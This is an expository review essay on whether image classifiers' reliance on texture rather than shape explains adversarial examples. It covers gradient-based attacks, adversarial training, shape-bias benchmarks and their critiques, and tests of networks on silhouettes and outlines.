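# Shape, Texture and Adversarial Examples: Does the Way Networks Recognise Objects Explain Why They Are Fooled?

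## Adversarial examples and the claim that texture explains them

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although people still see the original object. The alteration is often too faint for people to notice. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about why such inputs exist. One explanation, popular among people who compare machine and human vision, is that classifiers rely on surface texture where people rely on shape.

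### Classifiers and the networks inside them

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network labelled images and uses a loss function to measure how far its answers are from the right ones. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to shift each parameter to reduce the loss slightly. It shifts the parameters and repeats the process many times. Research on texture and shape mostly uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the network receives each photograph as a list of 150,528 numbers.

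A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of stripes, and uses the same weights everywhere in the picture. Later layers combine the responses of neighbouring filters, so each layer covers a wider region than the one before. A vision transformer starts by cutting the picture into a grid of patches. An operation called self-attention then passes information between any two patches, however far apart they are. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 models, including DINOv2-B/14, which cuts the picture into 16 rows of 16 patches.

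### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they studied, they found a barely visible change that worked. They got AlexNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, to label a set of unrelated photographs as ostriches. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still got 51% of the digits right after they added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, but fitted to the network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate images, so they are hard to dismiss as an accident of one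 network.

The search relies on the same calculus as training. A trainer takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and moves the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut this down to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

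$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the parameters and $L$ the loss. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. An $\epsilon$ of .007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change the classification made by GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network.

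Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that tiny changes to an image can fool a network because their effects add up across many pixels. Take a linear classifier with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If the attacker moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the total shift grows with the number of pixels, and images have many. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them. This argument doesn't involve texture, so it competes directly with the texture explanation.

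An attack is only meaningful if its size is limited, since enough change can turn any picture into any other. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by about 3% of its range. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by that much gives an L2 distance of about 12, out of a possible 388.

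Neither measure matches what people notice. Borji (2022) points out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that a slight rotation or shift of a picture is almost invisible to people yet produces a large distance, because it changes so many pixel values. Deformations such as rotating, bending or stretching move parts of an image around without adding a pattern to the pixels. A network's tolerance for deformations is therefore separate from its tolerance for adversarial perturbations, even though people easily tolerate both.

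### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the images afresh at each step and teaches the network to label the attacked versions correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

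In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that makes the loss on this image as large as possible. The defender then looks for parameters that minimise the average of these worst-case losses over the data $\mathcal{D}$, which is the outer minimum. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient-sign steps and brings the image back within the allowed limit after each one.

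Robustness is measured by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks they tested. They also found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to label ordinary images. A low worst-case loss guarantees robustness, but only to perturbations in $S$. A network that withstands every change of 8/255 may still fail under a larger change or a rotation, and this limitation causes much of the dissatisfaction with adversarial training.

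### The texture explanation, premise by premise

The texture explanation is the claim that networks are adversarially fragile because they rely on texture or local patterns where people rely on shape. Texture here means a repeating surface pattern, like fur or brickwork, that one can recognise from small patches wherever they lie. Global shape means the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

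1. Standard networks, those without adversarial training, classify by texture or other local patterns.
2. Small perturbations corrupt that evidence and spare shape.
3. People recognise objects by shape, and continue to do so when an object bends or when someone redraws it.
4. Small perturbations therefore do not fool people.

The premise about networks comes mainly from Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They put the texture of elephant skin on a photograph of a cat and showed it to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Its top answer was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, followed by indri (a lemur) and black swan. The premise includes the words "or other local patterns" because the role of texture is disputed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the texture claim, based on experiments that suppressed one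 cue at a time instead of setting two cues against each other. Ali Kayyam responds in *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that apparent evidence of shape use usually reflects the use of local fragments of contour. The texture explanation can hold in either case, provided that small perturbations damage short contours as readily as they damage fur.

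In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) illustrates the claim that perturbations spare shape. He attacked a photograph of a giant panda in several ways and ran a conventional edge detector over the results. At small perturbation budgets, the edge map stayed almost intact. He also argues that because far more pixels lie on an object's surface than on its boundary, a network that relies on surfaces gives an attacker more pixels to exploit.

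This is suggestive but not conclusive. An edge detector can still recover the outline, but a network trained to use outlines might not. That network would have to compute shape from the same 150,528 numbers, and an attacker could follow the gradient through that computation as through any other.

The step to the last premise also has a gap, because people may resist small perturbations for reasons unrelated to shape. One possible reason is that nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. At best, an attacker can use a network's gradient to make a perturbation and hope that it also fools people, so people have never faced the search that Szegedy and colleagues ran against AlexNet.

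### Three conclusions of different strength

Someone who grants all four premises could draw any of three conclusions. The weakest is that people and networks use different cues (the difference claim). A stronger one is that this difference makes networks fragile (the cause claim). The strongest is that a network which recognised objects by shape would be robust (the cure claim). A weaker claim could be true even if a stronger one is false. Networks could favour texture but be fragile because small changes to many pixels add up. Or texture could be one cause among several, in which case removing it would leave the others in place.

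Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, has made all three claims. In a 2021 talk reported by Communications of the ACM, he made only the difference claim for texture and shape: convolutional networks use a lot of texture information that people are insensitive to, and miss much of the shape information that people depend on. He went further in an interview the same year, Radical Ventures' *Exclusive Q&A with Geoffrey Hinton*, where he said that adversarial examples show that traditional convolutional networks are "doing it completely wrong". He added that GLOM, his design for a network that recognises objects by the relations between their parts, "may" get rid of adversarial examples, though GLOM was only an idea on paper at the time.

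Borji stated the cause claim most clearly in 2020, writing that people rely on shape while convolutional networks lean towards texture, and that this is "perhaps the main reason" the networks are susceptible to adversarial examples. He also made the cure claim, calling shape the key to robust models, though one of his two edge-based defences still includes adversarial training. By 2022 he had weakened the cause claim, attributing the fragility only "in part" to the abundance of texture pixels. He was firmer about the cure, however, and described adversarial training as a machine-learning trick that would not take the field far without new classes of models.

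More recent authors make the cause claim in passing. Doshi and colleagues list adversarial noise among the things that break models reliant on local, high-frequency shortcuts, but they reject the idea that a network should have to choose between shape and texture. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, the slides for his position paper, traces texture bias to the architecture of convolutional networks and dismisses data-driven remedies as patches. His experiments used small pictures of striped squares and dotted circles to test which cue prevails when shape and texture conflict. None of the tests included an adversarial attack, so they bear only on the difference claim.

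### An exchange on LessWrong

The comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, illustrate the disagreement over adversarial training well. The post takes the optimistic side. It attributes adversarial examples mostly to non-robust features and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Non-robust features are patterns that predict the correct label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. In high-dimensional spaces, a decision boundary can classify practically every natural image correctly and still run close to all of them.

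On this view, better methods, perhaps with more computing power, should fix the problem, and it is no reason to reject neural networks as such. The author's favourite evidence is how attacks look after adversarial training. To change the answer of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, an attacker has to delete part of the loop of a 9 so that it looks like a 7 or a 4. Perturbations that mislead adversarially trained photograph classifiers can also shift people's judgements.

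Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to the forum, was more pessimistic after watching a video about the arms race between attacks and defences and about attacks that the defender had not foreseen. Dai's impression was that networks put too much weight on high-frequency features (fine pixel-level detail), which suggests that their inductive bias, the built-in preference among patterns that would fit the training data, differs from that of people. Dai also thought that networks handle contradictory evidence badly, since they give a confident answer when fine detail and overall shape suggest different objects. In Dai's view, adversarial training is "merely patching symptoms" because it teaches the network to discount certain features without changing the bias.

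Another commenter replied that the emphasis on high-frequency features did not hold at scale and seemed specific to convolutional networks, citing ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer that favours shape far more than earlier models do. Dai wondered whether scale had caused this, or whether people had tuned architecture and training for a known shape benchmark while their models happened to grow. The commenter answered that researchers had predicted the trend long before anyone had the resources to test it, but conceded that adversarial examples "definitely still exist" for such models and would just look less weird to people.

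That concession matters more than the disagreement over scale. If an attacker can still fool a network that has come to favour shape, the difference claim is weaker, and the cure claim is weaker still. This poses no problem for the post's author, who never saw texture as the root cause. Dai's charge of patching symptoms is harder to assess because it depends on what adversarial training does inside the network. If it changed which cues the network uses, it would be doing more than treating symptoms.

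A third participant asked whether one could add high-frequency noise to the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried something similar on MNIST. Their standard network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training with random noise of the same size as the attack left the error rate between 86% and 91%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose.

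### What would count as evidence

The claim that networks recognise objects differently from people needs the least evidence. Researchers have to show people and networks the same pictures, which separate shape from texture, and compare their answers.

To test whether relying on texture makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, researchers have to change how much a network relies on texture, hold its architecture and the attack budget fixed, and measure whether robust accuracy changes. Evidence can also come from networks that have learned no textures. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights, before any training, already have adversarial examples. Under certain conditions on depth and width, a single gradient step finds one at an L2 distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$,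 where $\|x\|$ is the length of the image as a vector and $d$ is the number of input values. For an ImageNet picture, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so the change is tiny compared with the image. Networks can therefore be vulnerable without having learned any textures, but the theorem leaves open whether texture makes trained networks more vulnerable.

The claim that recognising objects by shape would cure adversarial vulnerability needs the strongest evidence. Someone would have to build a shape-based network without adversarial training and show that it keeps its robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Surviving a weaker attack is little evidence, because a step such as edge detection can block the attacker's gradient without making the network any harder to fool.

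Much of the published support is weaker than any of this and consists of correlations between robustness and shape bias. Shape bias is measured on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. It is the share of shape answers among a network's shape and texture answers. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) describes a growing body of work that ties non-robustness closely to texture bias. Among the findings it cites is that adversarially trained networks rely less on texture. But their robustness came from the training, and the shift towards shape may be a by-product. Doshi and colleagues found that shape bias rises with the budget used in adversarial training, while the ability to recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts stays flat. The paper also cites the finding that networks trained on stylised images, whose textures no longer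 match their objects, cope better with image distortion. Resistance to distortions such as blur or fog need not extend to adversarial attacks, which search for a network's weak points.

Comparisons between architectures can also mislead, because a design may raise both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, avoided this problem by comparing 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. Many correlations from earlier work disappeared. Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest, so a correlation across the whole collection can reflect little more than how many of them it contains. Accuracy under PGD attack was also unrelated to accuracy on most of the other benchmarks, so robustness to fog may be a poor guide to robustness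 to attackers.

Researchers have raised networks' shape bias and tested them on ordinary image corruptions, and the results go against the simple view that more shape bias makes a network more robust. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) pretrained some networks on stylised images and others on edge maps. Both methods raised shape bias, but pretraining on edge maps did not consistently improve robustness. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that as shape bias rose, networks usually did better on pictures in unfamiliar styles and worse on noisy ones. An adversarial perturbation is much closer to noise than to a change of style.

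## Measuring whether a classifier uses shape or texture

The texture explanation assumes that standard networks classify by texture or other local patterns. The best-known evidence for this is the experiment behind the cat with elephant skin, in which Geirhos and Michaelis showed the same pictures to people and networks. Researchers still use those pictures and the accompanying score. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports the score for nine networks, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) repeats the original conclusion that traditional convolutional networks favour texture. But two recent re-examinations argue that the pictures are a poor test of what a network relies on.

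### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and Michaelis first tried removing texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and line drawings. Networks recognised these much less often than people did. But the networks had only seen photographs, so they may have failed because the pictures looked unfamiliar. The researchers therefore wanted pictures that looked more like photographs and contained evidence for two different answers.

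The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. These covered 16 categories of animals (cats, dogs, birds, bears and elephants), vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and airplanes) and household objects (chairs, clocks, bottles, knives, ovens and keyboards). For an animal, the texture was typically a close-up of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so for these the researchers used pictures crowded with copies of the object, such as many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly, so that later errors could not be explained by a network's failure to recognise the original object or texture.

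They combined the two kinds of photograph by style transfer, a technique that itself relies on a network trained on ImageNet. The program runs both photographs through this network and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. It keeps the object photograph's responses together with their positions. From the texture photograph it keeps only a summary, the Gram matrix:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

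Here $F_i(p)$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$. The entry $G_{ij}$ is large if filters $i$ and $j$ tend to respond strongly in the same places, but it doesn't record where those places are. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture, step by step, until its filter responses resemble those of the object and its Gram matrices resemble those of the texture. This produced 1,280 pictures. In 80 of them shape and texture came from the same category, leaving 1,200 in which they conflicted.

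Ten people took the test. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200. The noise cuts short further processing in the visual system, which makes the comparison with a network that processes each picture in a single pass fairer. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told people that no answer was right or wrong. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 labels onto the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as cat.

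The score is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

The score is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16, another convolutional network, 17.2%. All four networks favoured texture, though AlexNet did so only mildly.

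### Where the preference for texture comes from

Convolutional networks could prefer texture because of how they are built, or they could learn the preference from their training pictures. To find out which, Geirhos and Michaelis made Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur might be covered in brushstrokes from a seascape, so texture no longer helps to predict the label.

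They checked this with BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that process a picture as a collection of small patches and cannot relate one patch to another. With patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right ImageNet label among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylised pictures, so it must have been using something that small patches do not contain. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 81%, against 22% after training on ordinary photographs, so the architecture can evidently learn to use shape when texture doesn't help.

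Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of texture bias in ordinary training. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set consisted of large letters built out of small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their architectures did not seem to make shape harder to learn.

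Hermann and colleagues had more success with data augmentation, which means altering training pictures at random so that a network sees more variety. Researchers usually crop each ImageNet photograph to a random rectangle, which may cover as little as 8% of it, and enlarge the result. Such a crop often cuts away the object's outline and keeps a piece of its surface. When they cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then returned to random crops and added colour distortion, blur and noise, which raised the shape bias to 36.1%. With larger crops, stronger distortions and longer training, it reached 62.2% without any stylised pictures, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

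The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far a picture was rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to differently altered copies of the same picture, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so SimCLR's higher shape bias probably came mostly from the alterations. Replacing convolution with a local form of self-attention made little difference (20.2% against 23.2%).

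These results count against Kayyam's view that texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks. They also weaken part of Dai's argument on LessWrong that networks have a different inductive bias from people because they rely on fine detail. If much of the preference for texture comes from the choice of photographs and crops, trainers can change it without a new kind of network.

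The preference also describes a network's answers more than the information inside it. Hermann and colleagues froze an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and fitted a linear classifier to its last convolutional layer. They could recover the shape in cue-conflict images 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% by guessing. In AlexNet, shape was easier to recover than texture. Both networks computed a good deal of shape information that had little influence on their answers.

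Later networks favour shape somewhat more. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, scored 624 ImageNet models on the cue-conflict images and found shape biases from about 10% to 60%. More accurate models tended to score higher, with a moderate correlation of 0.45. The most accurate model, which was not trained for shape, scored just over 60%, still far below the score for people.

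### Objections to the cue-conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Tom Burgert and three co-authors argue that the cue-conflict images favour texture answers from networks and shape answers from people. One objection is that the textures contain local shape. For example, pieces of chair are still visible in a picture of a boat with the texture of chairs. Geirhos and Michaelis had acknowledged that they counted a crowd of bottles as a texture even though a single bottle is a shape. A network that answers "bottle" may be recognising the shapes of the bottles' necks and shoulders.

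Style transfer also spreads the texture across the whole picture, including the background, while the object's outline occupies only a thin strip. Convolutional networks pool evidence from all positions, so the texture's larger area gives it an advantage. A control experiment by Geirhos and Michaelis supports this objection. They cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. People still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The researchers thought these pictures were harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less cleanly.

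The objection about people is that they answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment, but they did not repeat the cue-conflict test with names, so nobody knows how much the icons mattered. The icons seem unlikely to account for most of a score of 95.9%.

A more serious problem is that people often cannot recognise the textures. Geirhos and Michaelis had asked another ten people to ignore the shape and click on the texture. These people still leaned towards shape, and the researchers concluded that people find shape extremely hard to ignore. But Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this group had picked the right texture only 14.2% of the time, not far above chance. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22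 people to name both cues in each picture. They got 78% of the shapes right and 42% of the textures. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they could not identify the textures.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dropped the conflict and asked how much accuracy a classifier loses when one cue is mostly missing. They took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, most of them chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently, and altered them in four ways:

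- To suppress global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid. Each tile is then about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts break up small parts and short contours too.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur or brickwork and keeps strong edges.
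- To suppress colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and the timing was the same as in the cue-conflict experiment. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, and could answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category more than half of the probability. The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

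| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

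The standard ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy without most of the texture, but only 27.6% after the finer shuffle. Shuffling preserves the texture inside each tile, so a network that relied only on texture should have lost little accuracy. The finer shuffle also reduced people's accuracy the most, but they kept 76.3%. With modern training, the same architecture kept 61.8%, and CLIP almost matched people. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two newer compact convolutional networks, kept only 24.0% and 21.7%.

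Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the alterations to the images were not equally strong. They measured that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The network may have lost less performance from the filter partly because it removed less.

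Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures avoids this difficulty. The filter lowered people's accuracy by about 2% and the standard ResNet-50's by about 20%. This result partly favours the texture explanation, because it shows that the network depends on texture more than people do, even if it also depends on local shape.

The small number of categories matters too. A classifier needs little texture to tell a dog from a truck, but it may need much more to tell two breeds of terrier apart. When Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept on average 62% of its accuracy under texture suppression and 24% under local-shape suppression. The loss from removing texture was nearly twice as large as with 16 categories, though local shape still mattered more in 88% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included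 zebra, corn, guacamole and stone wall, which one might well expect to recognise by their surfaces.

Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, the researchers copied only the seams of a shuffled picture onto the original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.540, while shuffling the tiles reduced it to 0.069. False edges therefore account for a large part of the drop, though the seams also interrupt some real contours. The seams barely affected ConvNeXtV2, which scored 0.911 with them, but shuffling reduced its score to 0.347.

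Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can isolate shape, texture and colour completely, and that their alterations may affect networks in unintended ways. They also note that some modern training methods resemble the alterations used in the test. For instance, the modern ResNet-50 had trained on photographs with rectangles from other photographs pasted in, and its better score may be partly due to this exposure to false edges. The researchers also acknowledge that testing people with brief glimpses and 16 categories may not represent everyday vision.

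When they repeated the network tests on other kinds of pictures, ResNet-50 networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied much more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. This agrees with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that the training data matter more than the architecture.

### Preference and sensitivity

Kim and colleagues object to the shape-bias formula as well as to the pictures. Suppose one network names the shape in 8% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 2%, while another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%:

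$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 0.8$$

Both networks have a shape bias of 80%, but the first gives an answer that matches neither shape nor texture for 90 pictures in 100, and the second never does. The formula counts only the answers that match one of the two cues and gives the share that match shape, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue.

Hermann and colleagues found that training on rotation raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%. Shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2% of all pictures, while texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. The shape bias therefore rose mainly because the network became much worse at recognising texture, not because it became better at recognising shape.

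Restricting the answers to a few categories also distorts the results. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third, but the test does not include rabbits, its answer is counted as "cat". Kim and colleagues found that, under restricted scoring, convolutional networks matched the shape in 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 30%. When they counted the networks' top answers among all ImageNet labels, shape matches fell to 4% and texture matches to 21%.

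Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, uses 6,000 new pictures, each containing only one cue. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. To make a shape picture, a program separates the object from its background, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. These include contours inside the object, so the picture contains both local and global shape. To make a texture picture, the program cuts patches from inside the object, away from its boundary, and rearranges them. The researchers then removed pictures that came out badly. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

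For each picture, the researchers find the rank $r_i$ of the correct label in the network's full list of guesses, and average the reciprocals:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct first guess counts as 1, a correct second guess as 1/2 and a correct hundredth guess as 1/100. A network with those three results would average about 0.50. Its accuracy would be only 0.33, because the second and third results would both count simply as wrong. The researchers compute one sensitivity for shape and another for texture. Alongside these separate scores, they report a preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

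The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, so it had almost no preference on these pictures. A BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide scored 0.052 for shape and 0.719 for texture, as expected for a network that cannot follow a contour over any distance. One modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's scores to 0.831 for shape and 0.674 for texture. On the old cue-conflict images, the same recipe slightly lowered its shape bias, from 22.2% to 20.5%, so the older score did not reflect the large improvement in recognising shape.

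The even result for ResNet-50 depends on the choice of categories, though. The shape test uses hourglasses and the texture test uses strawberries, and either score might have been higher with other objects. When Kim and colleagues tried categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, training methods designed to encourage reliance on shape no longer produced a statistically significant shift. They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it also means the results may not extend to the many objects without a distinctive shape or texture.

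Their validation of the test is partly circular. They decided in advance how each training method should affect the balance between shape and texture, then counted agreement with these expectations as a sign that the test worked. For example, they expected adversarial training to favour neither cue, but a test should show whether that is true.

REFINED-BIAS also differs from the cue-conflict experiment because it measures what a network can recognise from one cue alone. A network that can use both cues may still rely on one of them when both are present. Kim and colleagues note that their contour pictures may not capture an object's three-dimensional form or its appearance from different viewpoints, that removing every trace of shape from a texture remains an open problem, and that the test needs more categories.

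### Texture in unaltered photographs

All of these tests use artificial pictures. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) tried to measure how texture influences the classification of ordinary photographs. They first showed networks synthetic pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded which object labels the networks assigned. The pictures contained no objects, yet more than 25,000 of them received an object label with over 96% confidence. The results gave the researchers a profile of the labels that each kind of texture tends to produce.

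They then compared a network's output for a photograph with these profiles, and assigned the photograph the texture whose profile was most similar. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the texture most typical of their class and photographs with other textures. The researchers also examined ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks confidently misclassify. More than 90% of them had a texture other than the typical one for their correct label.

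The method makes such results likely whatever the network relies on. If a network mistakes a photograph of a dragonfly for a honeycomb because of the dragonfly's outline, its output will still resemble the output for honeycomb texture, and the method will assign that texture. Hoak and colleagues checked the assignments against the judgement of ten graduate students, who chose the same texture out of four options 61% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but in many photographs people did not see the assigned texture. The result for isolated textures is firmer. It shows that texture can be enough for a confident answer, but not that texture decides the answer when an object is present.

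The evidence therefore still supports the broader form of the premise, at least for standard networks, which rely heavily on local patterns and need texture more than people do. It no longer supports the stronger claim that these networks classify ordinary photographs mainly by texture. For newer networks, even the broader form is in doubt, since some of them handle shuffled tiles nearly as well as people do.

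The next step of the texture explanation is harder to defend if standard networks rely largely on short contours. Small perturbations should then corrupt those contours too, but the contours in Borji's edge maps stayed almost intact.

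## Local contours and global shape in networks

A claim that a network "uses shape" can mean that it relies on local shape (short contours, corners and small parts, wherever they lie) or on global shape (how those pieces fit together). An ordinary photograph contains both, so a correct label doesn't show which one the network used.

Suppose someone cuts a black silhouette of a left-facing bear at mid-height, flips the lower half horizontally and rejoins the halves. The head still faces left, but the paws now point right. Nearly every short stretch of the outline still belongs to a bear, so a classifier that only counts these pieces would label the image "bear" about as confidently as before, while one that depends on how the pieces fit together would find no good match.

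The opposite change keeps the bear whole but replaces its curves with straight lines. This preserves its proportions, but few short stretches of the outline look like part of a bear. A classifier that relies on global shape should still label it a bear, while one that relies on local contours should favour a label for something with straight edges. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, on a bear much like this. People recognised the bear easily, but the network's top five labels included warplane, stretcher and studio couch. It gave the black bear label a probability of 0.03%, less than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 labels.

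### Silhouettes, glass figurines and outlines

Baker and colleagues used the bear and many other pictures to test whether AlexNet and VGG-19 could recognise objects without their usual surfaces. People could name the object in every picture. The table shows how often VGG-19, the better of the two networks, gave the label that matched the shape.

| Pictures | First answer correct | Correct label among top five |
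|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 5 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Glass figurines | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Outlines | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". "Envelope" was among its top five answers for 19 of the 40 outlines, presumably because they were white with thin dark lines, like envelopes. Colour also mattered. When the researchers turned the black silhouettes white on a black background, the network had the correct label in its top five for only 7 of 40, although the shapes were the same.

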